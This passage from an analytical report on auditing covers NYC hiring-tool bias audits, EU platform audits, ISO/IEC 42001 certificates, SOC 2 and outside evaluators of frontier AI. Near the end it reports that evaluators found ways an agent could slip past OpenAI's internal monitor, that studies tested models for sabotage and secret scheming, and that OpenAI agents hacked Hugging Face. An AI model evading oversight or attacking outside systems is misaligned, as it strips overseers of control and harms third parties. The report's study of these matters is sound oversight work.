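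Defenders of delegation point out that flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on it. No US airliner crash killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. In January 2020 a committee appointed by the US transport secretary found the system effective and advised keeping it. A regulator without Boeing's specialists would probably have missed some of the faults they found.

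This record shows that delegation is compatible with a high level of safety, but not that it caused the improvement. Engines became more reliable, cockpit systems began to warn pilots of terrain and other aircraft, and airlines improved their training. Most airliners flying in the 2010s also had designs approved before 2009, while the FAA still chose the engineers. Both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines, so the US record leaves out all 346 deaths.

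Delegation is therefore easiest to justify where the regulator chooses the people who do the work, hears from them directly and can take the work back. The FAA could take back the final checks on finished aircraft because it had inspectors who could do them, but it did not have the thousands of people it would have needed to take back all design approval. A regulator that delegates the assessment of AI systems because it has no experts would also be unable to take the work back, so its threat to withdraw a developer's authority would not be very convincing.

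## Audits of hiring algorithms and online platforms

New York City's Local Law 144 already requires outside audits of software that screens job applicants, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires them for the largest online platforms and search engines. Under both laws, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. New York's law prescribes a single calculation, while the EU's requires the auditor to judge whether the company complies with a long list of broad duties.

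### Who may audit a hiring tool

New York City's Local Law 144 passed in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

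The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which includes the city's rules for applying the law, defines an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgment on everything within the audit. Anyone who helped use, develop or distribute the tool is ineligible, as is anyone who works for the employer or the tool's vendor, or has a significant financial interest in either, at any point during the audit.

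New York City's rules do not mention auditors who hope to win next year's contract or who get a job offer after the audit ends. They also do not require auditors to know statistics or employment testing. The city neither approves auditors nor keeps a list of them, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), and a vendor may commission the audit of its own product.

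### How the impact ratio works

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. In the city's example, the tool selected 95 of 226 Black men (42.0%) and 215 of 412 White men (52.2%), the highest rate. The impact ratio for Black men is (95 ÷ 226) ÷ (215 ÷ 412), or about 0.81. The auditor repeats this for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two.

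Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 may keep using it under this law, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

The city's example also shows how much a single selection can change these ratios. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, giving them an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women make up less than 1%, so an auditor could leave out the only ratio in the example below 0.8. The exemption has a sound statistical reason, but it tends to remove the same small groups from every audit.

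Missing data can matter even for large groups. The example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race the auditor did not know. If only two of them were Black men whom the tool had rejected, the ratio for Black men would fall just below 0.8.

When a tool scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and all of them are men, no woman gets an interview.

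### What a good ratio leaves out

An impact ratio does not measure whether a tool picks good employees. Software that chose applicants by coin toss would usually score close to 1.0 in a large sample. To find out whether the tool works, an auditor would have to compare its scores with later job performance, and the city does not require this.

The required calculations also leave out disability, age and pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Groves and colleagues, who studied public comments on the city's rules and traced this narrow scope partly to industry lobbying. An employer's published audit of a video interview tool could therefore be complete and accurate without showing that the tool marks down applicants with a speech impairment.

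Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits by 11 auditors, all they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. About three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, for which the city sets no requirements. Some of those auditors had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the resulting audits provide no information about the tool.

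Audits that used real records also had problems. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. If one employer interviews the top half of scorers and another the top tenth, a pooled ratio may not accurately describe either employer. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some underlying results.

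In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the ratios by assuming, for one group at a time, that everyone with missing data belonged to that group. Under that assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share was 28%. Both percentages reflect uncertainty in the published ratios, so they don't measure how many tools discriminate.

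Some auditors and vendors still made confident claims. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Employers that publish nothing

Most employers have posted no audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a hiring tool. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it probably underrepresents low-wage work.

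The study could not determine how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights a tool's score equally with an interview therefore needs no audit, even if another employer using the same software does. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

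Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants or a federal agency win a much larger case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

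This evidence of selective publication is only suggestive, because the auditors were describing their own experience, not a representative sample. The later collection also looks less favourable, since 53% of its audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are closer than they seem, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is included in the 53% if any of them is below 0.8.

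DeAngelo's definition of audit quality assumes that any fault an auditor reports reaches the people relying on the audit. In New York, the auditor reports to the employer, which controls what the public sees, so even a competent and honest auditor can leave job seekers no better informed. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring every audit to be sent to a public register. This would help, provided auditors also had to tell the city which audits they had carried out.

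### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of these concerned the auditor's independence, and others the data and methods or how the company had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, one of the firms that most often carry out these audits.

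The city had relied mainly on complaints to find violations and received very few. The low number is weak evidence of compliance, because rejected applicants usually can't tell that a tool was involved. Complaining was also difficult. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, operators misrouted 75% of them, and one told the caller to complain to the employer.

The department lacked technical expertise and had arranged for help from the city's technology office. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that it did not consistently use that help when deciding whether a tool fell under the law. An audit law needs an enforcer who can recognise a bad audit. The city did not find the other potential violations, which suggests that its staff could not recognise bad audits or did not look closely enough.

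The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to review audits more thoroughly and check whether employers renewed them each year, but declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

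Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, has a larger budget and more staff, and that his early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

### Independence rules for platform audits

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties include assessing and reducing the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. Article 37 requires each company to pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year.

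Its rules on auditors are considerably stricter than New York's.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Other work for the company | No past role in using, developing or distributing the tool | No non-audit services related to the audited matters for 12 months before or after the audit |
| Length of engagement | No limit | Ten consecutive years at most |
| Fee that depends on the result | No explicit ban | Banned |
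| Expertise | No specific requirement | Proven expertise in risk management and technical competence |
| Conclusion | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | Positive, positive with comments, or negative |

Without the ban on consulting after the audit, a platform could reward a lenient auditor with a consulting contract. The ten-year limit is long, however, and even Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep its pollution auditors honest. The platform can also replace its auditor after any audit.

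*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor must aim for "a reasonable level of assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes the Commission's draft rules for these audits, which borrowed three ideas from financial auditing. The auditor should consider how likely a breach is to begin with, how likely the platform's own controls are to miss it, and how likely the audit is to miss it too. If the first two risks are high, the auditor should test more to reduce the third.

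The report must give one of the three opinions in the table. If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the report must also recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to Article 37 as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform then has a month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations or justify an alternative. Under the Commission's final rules, the auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The conclusions on individual duties are therefore more informative than the overall opinion, which is the same whether a platform fails one duty or twenty.

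### Who audited the platforms

*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that in the first round of audits, published in late 2024, EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. EY also audited YouTube, Google Search, Apple's App Store, Pinterest and Snapchat, and *Doing Audits Right* (2025) cites those audit reports.

EY was already the financial auditor of Meta, Alphabet and Apple. Article 37 allows this because its ban covers only non-audit services. A large firm has staff, an established method and a reputation to protect. But a harsh opinion on a platform could strain the firm's much older relationship with the company that owns it.

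The Commission investigates platforms itself, and its findings could in principle be used to check the auditors' work. In October 2025 it announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. It also objected to how Facebook and Instagram handled reports of illegal content and appeals against moderation decisions. That December it fined X €120 million over its paid "verified" checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

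A preliminary finding by the Commission contradicts an auditor only if the auditor found the company compliant with the same duty over the same period. An overall negative opinion based on a different failure would not show that the auditor had caught the problem. The first audit reports date from 2024, and the Commission may have relied on later evidence. Companies can also contest preliminary findings. Even when the duty and the dates match, the auditor and the Commission may agree on the facts but interpret the law differently.

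### When the criteria are vague

Interpretations are likely to differ because many of the Act's duties are broad. A platform must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has identified. If one of those risks is to teenagers' mental health, an auditor can quickly confirm that the company wrote an assessment, held meetings and assigned staff. It is much harder to establish whether teenagers are better off, or how much better off they must be for the measures to count as effective. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) asks whether an AI system should pass at 50%, 80%, 81% or some other threshold.

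When criteria are vague, even an honest auditor tends to check form rather than substance. Raji and colleagues point to audits of companies' environmental and social performance, whose standards can be so broad that a certificate gives investors little practical assurance. An auditor who fails a company under such a standard also has little to cite when the company objects.

Audit firms have complained that the Digital Services Act gives them too little to measure compliance against. Under their professional standards, they may accept this kind of work only if suitable criteria exist. Critics answer that the platforms themselves have helped supply the missing criteria. Under the Commission's rules, a platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor draws on them when setting the audit criteria.

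This arrangement is defensible, since an auditor needs to know how a company understands its duties before testing whether it meets them. The auditor is also free to reject a weak benchmark, but doing so means disputing the law with a paying client while having little official guidance to rely on. The Commission could reduce the problem by publishing its own benchmarks for the duties that auditors find hardest to judge.

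More precise criteria help only if they measure the right thing. New York's impact ratio is precise, but it omits most of what an applicant would want to know, and auditors have not applied it consistently. The formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The city also leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

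The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user. This is one of the Act's narrower duties and is easier to audit well. Confirming that the setting exists does not show that it works. To test that, an auditor could create accounts with very different viewing histories, switch them all to the setting, and see whether their recommendations still reflect those histories.

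## Certificates for AI management systems and the bodies that accredit certifiers

Under New York's hiring law and the Digital Services Act, a company can hire an auditor whose competence no public body has checked. In the older system for certifying how organisations manage quality, security and environmental risks, a national accreditation body assesses the certifiers, and accreditation bodies from different countries review one another. AI developers now buy certificates under this system too. In January 2025, Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, announced that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing the development and use of AI.

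### The chain above one certificate

Schellman, a US assessment firm, issued Anthropic's certificate. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a private non-profit, had accredited Schellman. According to IBM, another Schellman client, Schellman became the first certifier that ANAB recognised for this standard in 2024. ANAB belonged to the International Accreditation Forum, whose members reviewed each other's work and agreed to accept each other's accreditations. The forum merged into a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, in January 2026.

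| Who does the checking | Who pays | What they check | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schellman | Anthropic | Whether Anthropic's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 | No certificate until Anthropic corrects serious faults; after certification, suspension or withdrawal |
| ANAB | Schellman | Whether Schellman is competent, impartial and consistent | Schellman corrects the faults or loses accreditation for some or all of its work |
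| Accreditors from other countries | ANAB, through membership fees and the reviewers' expenses | Whether ANAB assesses certifiers properly | Other accreditors may stop recognising ANAB's accreditations |

At every level, the body under review pays for the review. The customers who rely on the certificate neither choose nor pay the reviewers. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, treats income from clients as a potential threat to impartiality but allows it. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, sets out the standard's requirements clause by clause. A certifier must document the threats to its impartiality, consult a balanced group of interested parties about them, and show that commercial pressure does not affect its decisions.

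The audit has two stages. Auditors first review the company's documents and readiness, then visit to see whether the system works in practice. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major failures, but it can accept a plan for correcting minor ones. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision. The certifier then returns at least once a year and repeats the full assessment in the third year. If it finds serious or persistent failures, it can suspend the certificate, normally for up to six months, and then withdraw it.

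IBM reports that its certification by Schellman took less than three months and that the auditors found no failures to meet the standard. IBM attributes this to mature management of its AI. An undemanding audit could have produced the same result. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the audit report, which is confidential unless the client agrees to release it.

Confidentiality also helps a company that shops around for a certifier. Anyone may ask a certifier whether a certificate is valid, but the certifier may not normally reveal that it turned an applicant down. An applicant must disclose who advised it on its management system, but the standard's list of required information does not include earlier refusals. Manufacturers of medical devices in the EU now have to disclose such refusals. A company can also use an unaccredited certifier, because accreditation is voluntary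 for this kind of work.

### A certified process, whatever the model

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, set objectives, choose controls and check its own results. The organisation must list the controls it uses in a statement of applicability and explain why it left out others. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may give dangerous answers, and no level of capability at which a developer must stop. Two developers with very different attitudes to risk could therefore both qualify for certification.

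Auditors have to determine whether the management system is effective in practice and whether the company has achieved its objectives, but the company sets those objectives itself. If a developer promises to review every serious incident within 30 days, an auditor can check a sample of incidents to see whether it did. The company decides whether 30 days is too long in its own risk assessment, which the auditor reviews but does not replace.

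A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, and its holder may not suggest that the certifier approved a product. Some announcements come close to suggesting this. IBM wrote that its certification validated that its Granite models align with recognised practices for "safe and responsible AI", which a customer could easily take as approval of the models. Anthropic more carefully described its certificate as validation of a framework for managing risks, which it said included "rigorous testing and monitoring". Its certifier, Schellman, had to check that Anthropic had arrangements for testing, but the standard did not require Schellman to test Claude.

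The certificate can also outlast the models that existed when the auditors visited. A certified company must report changes that could affect its management system, such as a new owner or a major change in procedures. A new model built under the same procedures does not necessarily count as such a change, even if it can do far more harm than its predecessor.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

When Schellman certified Anthropic, no international standard specified what an auditor of AI management systems had to know. ISO/IEC 42006 did so six months later, in July 2025. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard* reported that Mark Thirlwell of the British standards group BSI warned at the time of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI had a commercial interest in that warning, since it sells certification and copies of the standard.

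| | General standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Additions in ISO/IEC 42006 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The certifier sets criteria for each kind of audit | Minimum experience and training for each auditor, and a list of subjects the team must know |
| Audit time | The certifier decides and records its reasons | A mandatory annex for calculating the time; the certifier may not cut the total |
| Consulting | No advice on management systems, and no internal audits for certified clients | No advice to these clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk |
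| Outsourcing of audits | Allowed under conditions | Banned |
| Insurance | Adequate cover | Cover in proportion to the client's turnover |

The experience requirements are modest for someone auditing a frontier developer. According to NABCB, an auditor needs an education equivalent to university level, four years' work in information technology or data protection, and one year's work related to AI. The auditor also needs 24 hours of training and some supervised audits. The team as a whole must understand the relevant technology, including machine learning, and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. This last skill is probably the most useful of the requirements, because it lets auditors start from a harm and work back to the paperwork.

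Until 2027, someone can qualify to lead an audit team with experience of three information security audits instead of three AI ones. This exception was hard to avoid because few people had audited an AI management system when the standard came out, but it means some of the first certificates will depend on the judgment of people who learned to audit information security. Requiring auditing experience is still sensible, given what Short and colleagues found about factory auditors.

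Rules on audit time guard against the kind of underpriced audit that was common in Gujarat. The annex on audit time is compulsory, according to the contents list published by ISO (2025). Certifiers that find faults must also schedule extra time to evaluate the corrections, so a team that finds many faults doesn't have to skip other checks. A minimum number of days makes very cheap audits harder to sell, though it doesn't ensure that auditors use the time well.

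The standard also covers secrecy, which matters more for AI developers than for most companies. Before the audit, the client must tell the certifier about any relevant material it will not show, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier decides it cannot audit properly without the material, it must refuse to go ahead until it gets access. The certifier knows that refusing may send the client to a competitor.

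Neither standard limits how long a certifier may keep a client or how many certificates it may sell to one. The ban on consulting doesn't remove the incentive to keep clients and sell them more certificates. IBM praised its "trusted, long-term relationship" with Schellman, which it said had helped IBM meet several compliance objectives. If a certifier refused such a client one certificate, it could lose the income from all of them.

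### How an accreditor watches an audit

An accreditor starts with the certifier's documents. On NABCB's checklist, the certifier names the procedure that covers each clause of the two standards, and the assessors mark each clause yes or no. This shows that the procedures exist. To find out whether auditors follow them, the accreditor sends assessors with an audit team to a client's premises. The assessors watch the team conduct interviews and check records but do not take part. The accreditor also visits the certifier's offices and reads a sample of its files.

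The UK's accreditation body, UKAS, has observed ISO/IEC 42001 audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. The first group in its pilot had seven certifiers, including Schellman and BSI, and the second had 12 more. In November 2025, BSI became the first certifier to gain UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). UKAS has since ended the pilot and now handles applications routinely (UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*).

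An accreditor's assessor can judge an auditor's competence well by watching an audit. The assessor will notice if the auditor accepts a policy document without asking for the logs, or cannot follow an engineer's explanation of how the company tests a model. Independence is hard to judge this way because the certifier and the client know about the visit beforehand, and few auditors would soften a finding in front of their accreditor. PCAOB inspectors, by contrast, choose from audits that are already finished. Accreditors also do not normally recheck the auditor's findings.

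Certifiers can also choose among accreditors to some extent. BSI holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from the British, Dutch and American bodies. Each assesses BSI separately, which could increase scrutiny. But accreditors earn fees from the certifiers they assess, and in the United States several of them compete. EU law prevents such competition within each member state by allowing only one national accreditation body. Elsewhere the main safeguard is international peer review, whose reviewers come from organisations that will also be reviewed.

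### SOC 2 reports and the accountants who check each other

Business customers often ask an AI company for a SOC 2 report, which describes its controls over security and, if the company chooses, other areas such as availability and privacy. Only an accounting firm may sign one. A Type I report gives the firm's opinion on the design of the controls on a particular date. For a Type II report, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

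A SOC 2 report is more informative than a certificate because it lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions found. A customer might learn from it that three of 25 sampled former employees kept their passwords after leaving. But companies usually release the report only under a confidentiality agreement, and many buyers check only that the report exists. It covers a model's behavior only to the extent that the company has included controls on that behavior.

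Peer review is the main check on the accounting firms that issue these reports. Every three years, another accounting firm reads a sample of the firm's work and gives the firm a grade of pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. The sample must include a SOC 2 report if the firm issues them. A firm with poor results must take corrective action and can eventually be expelled from the programme, which puts its licence at risk in most states. The firm under review chooses and pays its reviewer. PCAOB inspections replaced peer review for audits of listed companies, but SOC 2 work still relies on it.

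### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous author, writing as DeepDelver in *Delve*, accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of mass-producing SOC 2 reports. Drawing on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports, DeepDelver alleged that Delve's customers displayed web pages listing security measures they had never put in place. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), DeepDelver also alleged that audit conclusions existed before the observation period had ended and that reports marked controls as effective although evidence of tests was missing.

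Delve denied the claims, saying that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what the author called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. Workplace Privacy Report, a law firm's blog, treats the accusations as disputed. *The Delve Scandal*, a post by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, reports that Delve later left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, but the departure does not establish that the allegations are true.

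Delve's reply is right about who is formally responsible. If the allegations are true, the accounting firms signed opinions they had no basis for, and peer review failed to stop them. Peer review happens every three years, while a business can produce hundreds of reports in a few months, and a reviewer who samples a handful of files might see nothing unusual in any of them. A reviewer could easily compare the date the firm wrote each conclusion with the end of the observation period, since an auditor can't honestly conclude in March that a control worked until June.

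Captain Compliance reports that Delve's packages cost $6,000 to $15,000, including a Type II report and other certifications. At those prices, a customer could also reasonably have asked how many hours the auditor spent on the audit. A low price doesn't prove that an audit was bad, though, because software can make collecting evidence much cheaper.

### Adding tests of AI agents

Standard SOC 2 work also leaves out most of what is new about AI agents, which can take actions such as sending email or changing a database. In 2026 the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a service that addresses this by pairing a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC's own standard, which includes quarterly technical tests of agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a promising step but adds that better methods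 cannot guarantee credible results if the assessors lack expertise or independence. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements on who may provide it.

Quarterly tests suit products that change every few months much better than annual visits do. AIUC also insures AI agents, which gives it an unusual mix of incentives. If it insures an agent it has certified, it may have to pay when a lenient test misses a fault, but it also earns more premiums if more agents pass.

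### The UK's plan for an assurance profession

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers the whole UK market for AI assurance, the government's term for measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. It counted more than 524 companies with about 12,500 employees and identified four problems. Buyers could not judge the quality of the services. Providers struggled to hire people who combined technical, legal and auditing skills. Companies often withheld information that assessors needed. Research on new methods lacked funding and places for developers and assessors to work together.

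The department weighed three ways to raise quality. It could certify or register the individuals who do the work, certify particular processes such as a bias audit, or have UKAS accredit the firms. It prioritised certifying or registering individuals. Certifying processes could be slow and expensive, and could wrongly suggest that experts agreed on methods. A fixed method would also be hard to update. Accrediting firms requires standards to assess them against, and few existed. The department thought the other two approaches might work later, when the market was more mature.

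The department considered it too early to set up a regulated profession, even for individuals, so it chose to start with a code of ethics and a description of the skills required. It had also commissioned research with the Alan Turing Institute, which found that assurance firms relied on in-house training because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use to auditors.

Progress has been slow. The consortium that will write the code and the skills framework started work only in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the consortium, whose members include UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute (BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*). In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) reported that work was still under way on both documents and on a map of the information that developers should give assessors.

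The government has moved faster on measurement. In January 2026, it announced a £10.5 million Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). The centre will develop ways to measure how AI systems perform and help companies validate new assurance tools. Better measurement could eventually allow back-checks on more of what AI auditors examine.

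In 2025 the roadmap noted that no UKAS-accredited organisation certified people in AI assurance. PECB, a training and certification company, has since obtained UKAS accreditation to certify lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001. This credential covers auditing a management system, which is a different skill from finding a dangerous capability in a model.

Starting with individuals addresses competence more directly than independence, but TÜV SÜD's staff at Brumadinho did not lack expertise. A profession that can expel members can also strengthen independence, because an auditor who could lose the right to practise has a personal reason to refuse an improper request. However, the British code will be voluntary, so an auditor who breaks it could keep working unless customers insist on registration.

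## The outside evaluators of frontier models

Certifying an AI management system does not require anyone to test a model. A small group of non-profits, government institutes and commercial firms tests the most capable models, and some have begun to test developers' internal safeguards as well. They mostly carry out evaluations, not full audits, and they work by agreement with the developer, which decides what they may see and for how long.

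### Who funds the evaluators

METR is a Californian non-profit that studies what AI agents can do and whether they might escape human control. Its funding comes from donors, including foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. AI companies also give it free use of their models. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers.

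That rule covers companies but not their staff. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR is open to donations from employees of AI companies, as long as they are not senior decision-makers and their gifts stay below half of its funding. Many such employees own shares in their employer, so a damaging report could cost a METR donor money. Barnes listed this, along with the free model access, among METR's conflicting incentives.

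Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023 with philanthropic money, tests whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions. It now also markets monitoring software, so a company it assesses could become a customer. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors cash or free use of its models, though some decline the money. It says neither form of compensation depends on the result.

Taxpayers fund the two main government evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and inherited voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. Both evaluators need developers' cooperation, though not their fees. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK institute tested whether four models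 would sabotage safety research, they could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's three models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. Governments also have their own interests. The UK, for example, has signed agreements with both companies on using AI in public services.

Commercial evaluators depend on clients most directly. Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking abilities for OpenAI and Anthropic, raised $80 million from investors in 2025. The head of AI at Booz Allen, a defence contractor that evaluates AI systems for its clients, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and omit other things, such as how often a model creates security holes in software.

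### The undisclosed sponsor of FrontierMath

Readers can allow for a conflict of interest if they know about it. In November 2024 the non-profit Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them; no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch first disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark after that announcement, in an updated version of its paper.

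In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also turned out to have access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch said it would withhold the solutions to 50 further problems so that it could check OpenAI's results independently.

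Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported, but the public version was a different model with less computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. The arrangement lacked independence in appearance, because for a month after the announcement, most people who read the 25% figure did not know that OpenAI had paid for the test and held most of the answers.

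Epoch AI's *Support us* page now lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including about $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Coefficient's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Readers can trace this kind of indirect tie from a list of donors, but they have to look up the donors' investments themselves.

### METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring

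Evaluators used to test mainly finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most serious risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. It also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model.

OpenAI uses one AI model to review what its internal AI agents do and flag suspicious behaviour to staff. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one employee from each of the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research tried to find ways around this system. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) explains that the pair could read OpenAI's internal code, documentation and instructions to the monitor, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. According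 to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), they worked with an escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

They found several ways in which an agent could have avoided or defeated the monitoring.

The evaluators described these flaws in a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. METR published its own account on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended. OpenAI redacted the details of one method, which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. It is reasonable to withhold working instructions for evading a safeguard that is still in use, but outsiders then have to take the evaluators' word for how serious the flaw was.

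OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but Constantin reports that they have not evaluated that claim. OpenAI's staff had noticed one of the gaps before the visit and closed it while the evaluators were there. The review covered the system only as it stood on 21 July and left out changes already in progress. OpenAI has since provisionally agreed to a second assessment by METR, which could show whether the patches work.

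The review examined substance more closely than most audits do. The evaluators attacked OpenAI's monitor itself, whereas a certifier might have confirmed that the company had a monitoring policy and that someone read the alerts. But nobody had set a pass mark beforehand, so the review listed faults without a verdict on whether the system was good enough.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

METR also investigated an actual failure, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days in July 2026. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. According to the full report, the original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice because the first data were too limited. METR stated that, except where noted,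 OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

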